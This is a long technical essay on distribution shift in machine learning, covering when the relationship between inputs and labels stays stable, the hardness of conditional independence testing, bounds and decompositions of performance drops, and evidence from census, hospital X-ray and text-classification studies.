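Suppose that the original clinic in Table B never recorded age. In its records, 82.5% of patients with a raised result and 26.7% of those with a normal one are ill. Another clinic, where these are the rates in *both* age groups, would produce the same records. In either case, the new clinic can observe without diagnoses only that raised results have gone from 40% to 56%. But a patient there with a normal result has a 58.2% chance of illness if the original clinic is the one in Table B, and a 26.7% chance if it is the other one. No statistical method can tell the two cases apart, because the data are identical.

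*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that an alarm based only on inputs is a poor guide to harm, because it can miss harmful shifts and flag ones that hardly affect accuracy. The paper tested a monitor for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that make predictions for new tables of data. Permuting the class labels of the test cases without changing the inputs reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of ten datasets, but the monitor's area under the curve for distinguishing shifted from unshifted data stayed within 0.03 of its baseline. Changes in class proportions hardly affected accuracy, but the monitor detected them wherever they changed P(X) substantially.

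Knowing what share of the new clinic's patients are ill can help show whether P(Y | X) has changed. In Table B, applying the source's label probabilities to the new clinic's test results predicts a share of 57.9%. If a survey finds 75.4%, P(Y | X) must have changed. A match would be weaker evidence that P(Y | X) is the same, since a rise at one input can offset a fall at another.

### Shah and Peters on continuous inputs

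The comparison of older and younger patients worked because many patients had exactly the same test result. A real blood test gives a number such as 7.3148, and perhaps no two patients have the same one. The statistician then has to compare patients with *similar* results, and can't be sure whether a difference in illness comes from age or from the small difference in results.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that testing conditional independence has no general solution. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, then its power, the chance of detecting dependence that is really there, is also at most 5% for every continuous distribution that violates it, however large the sample. Such a test does no better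 than one that ignores the data and reports dependence at random 5% of the time.

The proof starts from a population in which age (U) matters given the test result (X). It then changes each patient's result very slightly, far down its decimal places, so that those digits encode the patient's age. The full result then determines age, so age adds nothing and the independence condition holds. But the altered data are so close to the original data that a statistical test must report dependence almost equally often in both. If it detected the original dependence more than 5% of the time, it would also raise false alarms more than 5% of the time in the altered population.

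*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus separate noise. The two are independent given C, but to anyone who doesn't know which digit to look at, they seem strongly dependent and C seems irrelevant.

The theorem requires only the conditioning variable to be continuous, so it still applies to the clinic, where Y can be a diagnosis and U an age group. Shah and Peters point out that U can also indicate which population a case comes from, so comparing P(Y | X) between two clinics is equally hard. Their proof assumes that the number of cases from each clinic is random, and Lee and colleagues extended it to fixed sample sizes.

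#### Weaker guarantees and stronger assumptions

Most tests in use have a weaker guarantee than the one Shah and Peters require. For any one distribution that satisfies the condition, the false-positive rate settles at 5% or below as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all such distributions. Sutherland (2026) settled an open question in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* by proving that no test of this kind can detect every dependence, however much data it has. For any such test, the power against some dependent distributions ends up barely above the false-positive rate as the sample grows.

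The same paper has better news. Let Δ be a particular measure of conditional dependence, which is zero exactly when the condition holds. For any threshold δ and permitted false-positive rate α, Sutherland constructs a test whose power approaches

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ)

With α at 5%, the test's power is 100% for dependence at or above the threshold and 52.5% for dependence half as strong. It exceeds 5% for any dependence, however weak. Lowering the threshold as data accumulate would eventually detect any dependence, but the test would no longer control false positives.

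More tests become possible with assumptions about the data. If the inputs take a limited number of values, the shuffling test works. If the developer knows P(U | X), she can draw artificial ages from it and check whether the real ages predict illness better than the artificial ones do. She can also assume that the distribution of illness and age changes smoothly with the test result, which rules out codes in the thirtieth decimal place. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead uses the assumption that one variable tends to rise with the conditioning variable, as age might with the test result. Doctors can judge some of these assumptions, but not a claim about all continuous distributions.

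#### Correlating what the regressions leave over

Shah and Peters also proposed a practical test, the generalised covariance measure. In the clinic, the statistician predicts illness from the test result, and separately predicts age from the test result. For each patient, she multiplies the two prediction errors together to get R. If age adds nothing once the result is known, these products average zero, so she calculates

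T = √n · (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

and reports dependence if T is beyond about ±1.96. With Table B's probabilities and perfect regressions, 100 patients from the original clinic would typically give a T of about 5.

The false-positive rate approaches 5% if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. The product shrinks fast enough if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n. Instead of making an assumption about the whole joint distribution, statisticians can therefore judge how well two regressions predict, which they have much more experience doing.

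The test can miss dependence that changes direction. Suppose that, with Table B's age mix, illness is 18 points more common in older patients than in younger ones when the result is normal, and 32 points less common when it is raised. The products then average zero. A version of the test that weights the two results differently would find the dependence.

He and colleagues think that such tests fail so often in practice because the regressions are inaccurate, rather than because of hidden digits. If both regressions go wrong in the same region of X, their errors are correlated there and look like dependence. In two simulations of a related, more flexible test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rates were 21% and 10%. The higher rate occurred when the same features of X drove both the regressions and the dependence the test looked for. Tuning the test for more power can make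 false positives more likely, because the tuning may fit the regressions' errors. Adding test cases without improving the regressions can have the same effect, because a fixed error becomes significant once the sample is large enough.

### How much a small violation costs

A test checks whether the condition holds exactly, which it seldom will in real data. A developer usually needs to know how wrong the label probabilities could become.

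Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' expression for the error under latent shift, with its sign reversed, gives the change at an input x:

q(y | x) − p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · [q(u | x) − p(u | x)]

The differences in brackets add up to zero, so subtracting a constant c from every p(y | x, u) leaves the sum unchanged. Let c be the midpoint between the largest and smallest of these probabilities. Then no p(y | x, u) − c is larger in size than half the spread between them. The absolute differences in brackets add up to twice the total variation distance, which is the share of patients with result x who would have to change age group to turn one age mix into the other. Therefore

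|q(y | x) − p(y | x)| ≤ (spread of p(y | x, u) across u) × (total variation distance between p(u | x) and q(u | x))

With two groups, the bound is always exact. For a normal result in Table B, it is 0.65 · 0.485, or 31.5 points, which matches the change found earlier. With more groups, the bound can be loose. In the earlier example where the mix of three age groups changed but the effects cancelled, the spread was 60 points and the distance was 0.6, so the bound is 36 points even though the true change was zero.

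The developer can use the bound before seeing any data from the new clinic, if she knows how its age distribution will differ. Let k be the largest value of q(u)/p(u) divided by the smallest. Among patients with a given result, the odds of belonging to any set of age groups can change by a factor of at most k. A share whose odds change by this factor moves by at most

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

If the share of older patients rises from 50% to 90%, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so k is 9 and the label probabilities can change by at most half the spread. If the share rises only to 60%, k is 1.5 and the limit is about a tenth of the spread.

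This makes a test that finds no significant dependence more useful. If the clinic observes a gap of two points with a standard error of 4.6, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 11 points. If the gap is no larger than that, even a rise to 90% older patients would change the chance of illness after a raised result by at most about 5.5 points. The clinic can judge whether a change of that size is tolerable, which it couldn't do if it knew only that the gap was "not significant".

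### One number for an unknown change

If U is hidden, nobody knows the spread. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead describe the departure from conditional transportability with a single number η, in what statisticians call an exponential tilt. For a yes-or-no label,

q(ill | x) = e^η · p(ill | x) / [e^η · p(ill | x) + 1 − p(ill | x)]

At every input, the odds of illness are e^η times as high in the target as in the source. If η is zero, the probability of illness at each input is the same in both. Without outcomes from the target, the analyst cannot estimate η from any data, so they recalculate the model's target risk for a range of η values and check how much the conclusion changes.

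Knowing the target's true prevalence narrows the range to a single η. To find it, the analyst can average the tilted probabilities over the target's inputs for each η and choose the one whose average equals the known prevalence.

The coronary surgery study shows how widely estimates of a model's performance can range when the target's outcome rate is unknown. The source was 430 patients who had declined to join the trial and received surgery anyway, and the target was 337 trial participants who received surgery. Steingrimsson and colleagues fitted a model of death within ten years to about half of the source patients and used the rest for the analysis. In the source, 18.6% of patients had died. They assumed that the target's death rate could be anywhere from half to twice that, or 9.3% to 37.2%, which gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25. Across these values, the model's estimated Brier risk,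 which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Giving every patient a 50% risk would score 0.25, so the data on inputs can't be used to tell whether the model is reasonable or worse than that constant prediction. A firm estimate of the target's death rate would remove much of this uncertainty.

Some shifts fit the tilt exactly, such as label shift, which multiplies the odds by the same factor at every input. In Table A, matching the new clinic's prevalence correctly gives an η of zero, because the original probabilities already imply that prevalence.

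Table B does not fit the condition, because the odds of illness rise by a factor of 1.7 after a raised result (η = 0.53) but 3.8 after a normal one (η = 1.34). The single η that matches the true prevalence of 75.4% is about 1.11.

| New clinic in Table B | Ill after a raised result | Ill after a normal result | Accuracy of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source probabilities, no tilt | 82.5% | 26.7% | 78.5% |
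| One tilt that matches the prevalence | 93.5% | 52.4% | 73.3% |
| True values | 88.9% | 58.2% | 68.2% |

The tilt removes most of the error for normal results but only about half the error in the estimated accuracy. A sensitivity analysis over η covers only departures of one shape, and the true departure may have a different shape. The estimates also require a correct model of the source's label probabilities, whereas the doubly robust estimator for the case without a tilt can rely instead on a correct model of the odds of coming from each population.

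### A bound on the target error

When labelled cases from the target are available, Chen and Xia's two measures of shift give a limit on a model's error there:

target error ≤ source error + L_h · L′ · (covariate shift) + L · (γ*-concept shift)

L_h is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L′ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the output, and L is the most it can change per unit of change in the label. For absolute error, L′ and L are both 1.

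The old rule at the two clinics shows how cautious the bound is. If the distance between a raised and a normal result is 1 and β = 0, the bound in Table A is 14% + 16% + 11.2% = 41.2%, while the actual error at the new clinic is 15.6%. In Table B, the bound is 23% + 16% + 26.4% = 65.4%, while the actual error is 31.8%. The bound is higher for the clinic where the rule does worse, but both bounds are more than twice the actual error, which is too high to use as a forecast.

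Chen and Xia estimate both shifts from samples. With many inputs, even two samples from the same population look far apart, so for covariate shift they split each sample in half and subtract the distance between halves from the same population. For concept shift, they pair source cases with target cases and average the distance between the paired labels. This overstates the shift when labels are partly random. If the new clinic were an exact copy of the original one in Table A, two patients with the same result would still have different diagnoses about 24% of the time, and the estimate would be 0.24 instead of zero. In Chen and Xia's simulation with a true concept shift of 1, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 1.45 when it was 2. A large estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that the independence condition fails.

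On real data, the bound worked best for enzymes. The model predicted the temperature at which an enzyme changes state, with 60 enzyme families as the source and each of 120 others as a separate target. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors, and concept shift between families was large. For coloured digits, the bound followed the test error as training progressed. For PACS, a dataset of photographs, drawings and other styles of image, it was much looser but still moved with the error. The bound is probably most useful for comparing targets or training methods, and for using the estimates of concept shift to identify targets that need a closer look.

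### Dividing up a drop in performance

A hospital that finds its model doing worse at a new site wants to know whether the patients are harder to diagnose or the label probabilities are out of date. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop into three terms. Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the source and target, and let s be the shared distribution of inputs, which they usually take to be

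s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The total change in risk is then the sum of

1. E_s[r_S] − E_p[r_S], from moving the source's inputs to the shared ones
2. E_s[r_T − r_S], from changing P(Y | X) at the shared inputs
3. E_q[r_T] − E_s[r_T], from moving the shared inputs to the target's

For the old rule at the two clinics, the terms are as follows, in percentage points of error.

| | Table A | Table B |
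|---|---|---|
| Source inputs to shared inputs | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Change in P(Y \| X) | 0 | +13.3 |
| Shared inputs to target inputs | +0.8 | −3.8 |
| Total | +1.6 | +8.8 |

In Table B, the change in label probabilities alone would cause a larger drop than the total. The total is smaller because there are also more raised results, and the rule is more often right on those.

Retraining would recover only 7.2 of the 13.3 points, the part lost to outdated probabilities, because the second term also includes losses from cases that have become harder to classify by any rule. When this term is large, Cai and colleagues therefore suggest collecting new labels from the target or adding inputs that make the relationship with Y more stable. They suggest reweighting the source if the first term is large, and collecting cases of the kinds the source lacked if the third is large.

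The method needs labels from the target, though fewer than training a model would. The motivating example is a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. To find the shared inputs, the analyst trains a classifier to predict which of the two states a person lives in, and gives most weight to people whose state it can't predict confidently. The same calculation works with a network's representation in place of X, and can then show whether the information in that representation has a stable relationship with the label.

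The division depends on which distribution of inputs the analyst uses to compare the two populations. For Table B, averaging r_T − r_S over the source's inputs attributes 16.3 points to P(Y | X), while averaging over the target's inputs attributes 10.3 points to it. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little across the several shared distributions they tried.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) extends the idea to every part of a causal graph. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The analyst switches the parts from their source to their target versions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. Table B has only two parts to switch, P(X) and P(Y | X). Switching P(Y | X) accounts for 10.3 points in one order and 16.3 in the other, and the average is again 13.3.

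Attributions like these are hard to verify outside simulations. To check an attribution for a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the paper compared two attributes, wearing lipstick and having a slightly open mouth. Lipstick was easier to detect from the network's representation and more strongly associated with gender, so a change in how common it was should account for more of the drop. The check is plausible, but the paper calls it an ad hoc heuristic.

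Including U in the graph can change the diagnosis. If both clinics in Table B recorded age, the parts would be P(U), P(X | U) and P(Y | X, U), and only P(U) differs between the clinics. All 8.8 points would then be attributed to the age distribution, and the hospital would know that the relationship between age, test result and disease had not changed.

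## How often the condition holds in tabular, medical and text data

Nobody has measured how often the independence condition holds across real prediction problems. The hidden variable is usually missing from the data, and most studies report only how much accuracy falls in a new population. That fall can come from outdated label probabilities, harder cases, or both. A few studies give better evidence about the cause by dividing the fall into parts or changing one thing at a time.

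### Census, survey and health records

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closest to counting how often the condition holds in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with more than 86,000 model configurations. Using the three-term decomposition of lost accuracy proposed by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, they found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of shift. For example, a model trained to predict income from Californian census data did badly in Puerto Rico, and adding how well each person spoke English as an input narrowed the gap. The original inputs evidently left out something that affected income and differed between the two places.

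This finding is specific to the inputs used. A census form records perhaps a dozen facts about a person's work and household, so an unrecorded U could easily matter. The finding also can't distinguish a hidden variable becoming more common from a real change in how income arises, since both change P(Y | X).

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), has 15 yes-or-no tasks from finance, education, public policy, health care and politics. Models that did better in the source generally did better in the target too, and accuracy fell more where the share of positive cases had changed more. The second result doesn't establish that P(Y | X) had changed, because the share of positive cases also rose in Table A, where every label probability stayed the same.

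TableShift's target data comes from groups that are absent from the source, such as other regions or schools. If U is the grouping variable, the ratio q(u)/p(u) is undefined for these groups. These tasks are therefore harder than latent shift, and a predictor's failure on them may be due to the lack of overlap between source and target groups.

### Causal inputs against all inputs

A model whose inputs are exactly the direct causes of the label should keep working after many changes elsewhere in the system. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this helps in practice. They used 16 tabular prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several populations. For each task, they picked the inputs they most strongly believed to be causes of the label, and a wider set of "arguably causal" inputs.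 They then compared models using each set with models using all the inputs.

The models with all inputs were more accurate in every task, in both the source and target populations. Restricting the inputs to causes didn't reduce the drop in accuracy from source to target.

This result does not contradict the theorem about direct causes, because the theorem requires *all* of them. Nastl and Hardt consider its assumptions unlikely to hold in such data. If a survey records education but not health, the theorem guarantees nothing for a model limited to the recorded causes, and adding an input that merely indicates poor health can improve the model. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* gives this explanation for the result. Mild shifts may also explain it, since an unstable input can still improve predictions when U has changed only a little, as X₂ did in Pfister and colleagues' small model.

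So the advice to use only causes as predictors looks poor for ordinary tabular data. But comparing accuracies can't establish how often P(Y | X) changed.

### Is hidden confounding to blame?

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in hidden confounders to explain both why extra inputs help and why ordinary training does about as well as methods built for robustness. The experiments use eight TableShift datasets, with the same three sets of inputs as Nastl and Hardt. The table gives average accuracy in the target. XGBoost is a popular method that adds up many small decision trees.

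| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the arguably causal inputs, and the neural network did slightly worse when it was also given the other inputs. XGBoost's performance fell by 8.2 percentage points from source to target when it used all inputs, compared with 11.3 points when it used only the arguably causal ones.

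The low scores for invariant risk minimization (IRM) probably have little to do with confounding. A second experiment in the 2025 preprint tuned the training settings on five of the datasets. On diabetes, IRM was right for 42.5% of cases in the source, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points across repeated runs, while the ordinary network was right for 87.7%. A method that does this badly on source data has not trained properly. On three other datasets, IRM's accuracy varied by only about 0.01 points between runs, as happens when a model gives every case the more common label.

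The ordinary network transferred fairly well in the tuned experiment:

| Task | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 65.8% | 61.8% |
| Food stamps | 84.7% | 82.0% |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| Income | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Income is the most encouraging of these. If IRM always predicted the more common label there, its accuracy equals that label's share, which fell from 67.9% to 60.2%. The network's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points despite this shift of almost 8. Unemployment is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that everybody has a job would apparently be right for 96.6% of the source data. We can't tell from the accuracies alone whether P(Y | X) changed in any of the five.

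#### Estimates larger than a label allows

To show that hidden confounders had changed, the preprint estimated how much the inputs, X, and the labels, Y, depend on the environment, E, using mutual information. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The important quantity is I(Y; E | X), which is zero exactly when P(Y | X) is the same in every environment.

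A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of uncertainty, so learning the environment can't remove more than one bit. The preprint reports values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets, all above that limit. They would also be too high if they were measured in nats, where the limit is 0.69.

The estimates are also inconsistent with one another. The information that E gives about X and Y together is the same whichever of the two we count first, so

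I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X)

The preprint gives all four quantities. For readmission, the first three imply that I(Y; E | X) is 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078, but the preprint reports 2.032.

| Dataset | Reported I(Y; E \| X) | Value implied by the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 1.945 | 0.421 |
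| Unemployment | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (pupils' answers) | 0.367 | 0.247 |

I wouldn't treat the last column as the true amount of concept shift, because it relies on the same estimator. That estimator uses distances between neighbouring cases and suits continuous quantities, so two-valued labels may well have made it inaccurate.

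The preprint also tests each estimate against zero over ten random subsets and finds all the estimates significant. This shows that the estimator returns similar numbers each time, but a biased estimator would too. Shuffling the environments among the cases would have shown what the estimator returns when there is no shift.

Even correct estimates would not have identified the cause. A shift in a hidden confounder would change P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), but a new definition of the label or a different way of measuring the inputs can also change them.

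#### The claim that the shifts cancel

According to the main theorem, the terms for the various shifts cancel under a hidden confounding shift, so a good predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment. For a model that uses all of X, this cancellation means I(Y; E) = I(Y; E | X). The environment would have to be exactly as informative about the label after we have seen the inputs as before.

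When the inputs cause the label, the proof relies on two inequalities:

I(X; E | Y) ≥ I(X; E)

I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | X)

The justification is that conditioning on Y opens a path in the causal graph, while conditioning on X partly blocks one. But an open path doesn't determine how strong the dependence is, or whether conditioning increases or decreases the total dependence.

Rearranging the earlier equation gives

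I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)

The first inequality implies that this difference is at most zero, and the second implies that it is at least zero. The difference would then have to be exactly zero in every population with such a graph, which is far too strong.

A label that nearly copies the input is a simple counterexample. Suppose two clinics are equally large, and 10% of test results are raised at one and 90% at the other because their patients differ in U. Patients with raised results are ill and the rest are healthy, except in one case in a million, where U determines the label directly. Knowing the clinic provides about 0.53 bits of information about the label, but practically none once we know the test result. The first inequality fails, and the shifts don't cancel. One predictor works almost perfectly at both clinics without needing to learn anything specific to either.

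Near-cancellation may still occur in the eight datasets, where the preprint's estimates of I(X; E | Y) and I(X; E) never differ by more than 0.053. If the estimates are sound, this would be true of these datasets but wouldn't carry over to others.

The version of *When Shift Happens* presented at the 2026 ICLR conference does not correct the theorem. Its abstract still describes the result as proved, and Reddy and colleagues' slides repeat both inequalities. The slides omit the table of estimates, though the published code still includes the script that produces it. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Reddy, Verma and colleagues, 2026), argues that methods like XGBoost do well because they implicitly find stable environments. Its slides start from the same cancellation result, so this explanation of XGBoost's good scores needs another justification,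 although the scores themselves don't depend on the theorem.

#### When a proxy makes things worse

The more plausible part of the preprint's argument is that extra inputs help because they are proxies for the hidden confounder. Its claim that such inputs always reduce I(Y; E | X) is too strong.

Suppose that in each of two towns, half the people are older and half are poor. Poverty raises the chance of an illness from 10% to 40%, and age has no effect. A model given neither age nor poverty as an input predicts 25%, which is the correct overall rate in both towns. In the first town, 80% of older people are poor, and in the second only 20% are. If the developer adds age as a proxy for poverty, a model trained in the first town will predict a 34% chance of illness for older people, but the correct figure in the second town is 16%. Adding the proxy made a stable predictor unstable because the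 link between age and poverty differs between the towns.

### Hospital X-rays

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest evidence about shortcuts, because researchers can resample the images and see what happens.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai and Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital than on new images from the hospitals they were trained on.

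The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had the best internal result, with an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 at Indiana. The internal score is less impressive than it seems, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would be enough to score about 0.86. A network could do this easily, since networks trained to recognise the hospital system from the X-ray were right more than 99.9% of the time.

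Zech and colleagues then resampled the training images. When pneumonia was equally common at both systems, the network did about as well at Indiana as internally. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one system as at the other, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. The association between hospital and disease was therefore a cause of the gap.

It is harder to tell whether the failure came from a change in P(Y | X) or a lack of overlap. If an X-ray reveals its hospital but doesn't settle the diagnosis, even an ideal predictor for the two training hospitals would use the prevalence at that hospital. An X-ray recognisably from a third hospital has no counterpart in the training data, so the label probabilities at the training hospitals don't determine what to predict for it. Resampling the training data made the hospital useless for predicting the label, but it didn't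 create overlap.

#### Hip fractures and the scanner

A year later, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a more extreme case in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. The networks predicted all 20 better than chance and identified the scanner model almost perfectly.

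Badgeley and colleagues' model predicted fractures with an area under the curve of 0.78. The score fell to 0.67 when they chose test images in which fracture risk was balanced across patient traits. When they also balanced hospital procedures, it fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is consistent with guessing.

Here the training is the likeliest culprit. A radiologist can see most hip fractures on the image, and for those the scanner adds nothing to the diagnosis. The independence condition should therefore hold approximately for U = scanner, given the full X-ray. The network seems to have found the scanner and the patient's characteristics easier to learn than the fracture. (Some fractures are invisible on a plain X-ray, and for those the patient's age would be useful evidence even to a perfect reader.)

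### Other changes between hospitals

Hospitals differ in more than prevalence and equipment. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) group the sources of change by whether they affect the patients, how data are recorded or how diseases are defined. They write that in health care, several parts of P(X, Y) shift at once more often than not. This is an informed judgment, since they give no count, but their examples show why the latent-shift assumption is hard to satisfy in hospitals.

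A model may learn from body mass index measured by nurses and then receive figures that patients report themselves. If people understate their weight, a recorded value of 29 comes from heavier patients than before, and P(Y | X) changes even though the patients' health has not. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress, and a model trained on those records learned what the codes meant at the time.

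The "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care is subtler. Suppose 100 patients have early-stage cancer on the available scans, but 20 of them have small tumours elsewhere that the scans miss. If 90% of the other 80 survive and 60% of the 20 do, early-stage survival is 84%. Another 100 patients have late-stage cancer, and 30% of them survive. With a better scanner, the hospital reclassifies the 20 as late-stage. Early-stage survival rises to 90% and late-stage survival to 35%, although the same people live and die. A model that predicts survival from the recorded stage is now wrong for both stages. Reweighting groups of old patients would not be a sensible repair, because the hospital has to work out what its stages now mean.

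### A predictor of age that transfers

The predictor that transfers best among these examples is Steve Horvath's "epigenetic clock" of 2013, which estimates a person's age from methylation, a kind of chemical mark on DNA. In this case the label, age, causes the inputs. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, describe the clock's performance on outside cohorts as remarkable, though worse for some ethnic groups missing from the training data. They suggest that training on many tissues made the clock more likely to use marks whose relationship with age is stable.

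The condition fails when Horvath's clock, which predicts age from methylation, is applied to a cohort with a different age range. Age causes methylation, so the graph is U → Y → X. The failure does little harm because methylation almost determines age. Horvath reported a median error of 3.6 years on test data. Suppose the measurement alone gives a person's age with a standard deviation of 5 years, and that ages in each cohort follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. Moving the cohort's average age from 40 to 60 then changes the best prediction for a given sample by only 2 years. If the measurement's standard deviation were also 15 years, the same move would change the prediction by 10.

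The weaker results in other ethnic groups could have a different cause. If ancestry affects methylation directly, the same methylation pattern may indicate different ages in different groups. Overlap may also be poor, and Paul and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

### Text from several sources

How fully the input determines the label also seems to matter for text. Developers often combine documents from several sources, and the share of positive cases may differ between the sources for reasons that later disappear. For example, one hospital might deliberately collect notes about patients who use drugs, then switch to sending all its notes.

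Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, reproduced this problem with text classifiers. In training, 80% of documents from one source were positive, compared with 20% from the other. They swapped these rates in the target data. In both sets, positives and negatives were equally common, as were the two sources. A classifier that recognised only the source would therefore go from 80% accuracy to 20%.

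The table shows accuracy in the target for the worst of the four combinations of source and label. "Balanced" training removes the association between source and label by repeating documents from the rarer combinations or discarding documents from the more common ones.

| Training | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death, from hospital notes | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 37% | 51% |
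| Balanced by repeating | 87% | 47% | 58% |
| Balanced by discarding | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 85% | 40% | 51% |

The drug-abuse classifier still performed well even though the association had reversed completely. A plausible reason is that its task is to find something written in the note. Someone who has read that a patient uses cocaine doesn't need to know which hospital the note came from. Predicting whether a patient will die is different because two patients with very similar notes can have different outcomes. For that task, the hospital is real evidence in the training population, and an ideal predictor would use it.

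By Bayes' rule, the same change in U can barely affect P(Y | X) in one task and change it greatly in another. Reversing the ratio multiplies the odds of a positive label by 16 for notes from one source and divides them by 16 for notes from the other. If a note's source is recognisable, a 50% chance of a positive label becomes 94% or 6%. But if the words themselves favour a positive label by 1,000 to 1, the chance is above 99% whichever source the note came from.

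This fits the first two columns, but Tan and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with an ideal predictor for the target, so they can't say how much of the loss came from changed label probabilities and how much from poor training. Balancing improved the prediction of death by ten points, which shows that the classifier had relied on the source under ordinary training. Even with balancing, it classified fewer than half of the worst group correctly. Either the notes contain little evidence about who will die, or the network makes poor use of them. Another possible explanation for the hate speech results is that the two collections came from different research projects, which may have set different thresholds for what counts as hate speech.

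More elaborate methods didn't help much. Fifteen of them, including IRM, averaged between 56% and 62% over the three tasks, compared with 57% for ordinary training and 64% or 65% for balancing. Stopping ordinary training earlier would not have solved the problem, because the classifier never did nearly as well in the target as in the source at any point during training. Tan and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced the source with a patient's sex, the race mentioned in an online comment or the genre of a text.

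In these experiments, worst-group accuracy in the source was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy in the target. In TableShift, by contrast, models that did better in the source generally did better in the target. But TableShift compared many kinds of model, some much better than others, while Tan and colleagues compared five runs of the same training method with different random starting points. When runs look equally good in the source, small differences in how much they rely on the shortcut can determine which does best in the target.

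The strength of the association predicted worst-group accuracy much better. Tan and colleagues varied it from ten to one in one direction to ten to one in the other, and worst-group accuracy was nearly linear in the logarithm of the ratio. A straight line accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation, depending on the task. A developer who has recorded the sources can therefore draw this line before deployment and see how quickly accuracy would fall.

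In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) separate the shifts that language models face into observable and unobservable parts, and argue that established methods deal only with the observable part. The unobservable part can bias both a model's training and estimates of how well it will do on new text.

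## What can be done when the condition fails

If a change in the age mix spoils the predictions in Table B, the obvious remedy is to give the model each patient's age. Under latent shift, P(Y | X, U) is the same in both populations, so a model with both inputs stays correct whatever the age mix. The best rule then predicts illness for everyone except younger patients with a normal result. This rule raises accuracy from 77.0% to 85.0% at the original clinic and from 68.2% to 82.6% at the new one, where no rule based only on age and test result could do better.

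A developer often can't add U as an input. The new clinic may not record U, or a law may forbid its use, as can happen with race or sex. U may also take values in the target that never occurred in the source. And if U and the label merely share a common cause, as in the third simulation by Blaas and colleagues, adding U doesn't make the model stable.

### When only the training records include U

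Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that an organisation may collect demographic details while it builds a model and not have them when it uses the model. If it has unlabelled inputs from the target, it can still estimate how the mix has changed. At the original clinic, 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have a raised result. At the new clinic, 56% of all patients do. If π is the unknown share of older patients there, then

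0.60 · π + 0.20 · (1 − π) = 0.56

which gives π = 90%. Putting this share into the mixture formula gives the correct new chances of illness, 88.9% and 58.2%. Decisions based on these figures are right for 75.4% of patients, halfway between the old rule and the rule that uses each patient's age. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, and can repeat the calculation for a third clinic.

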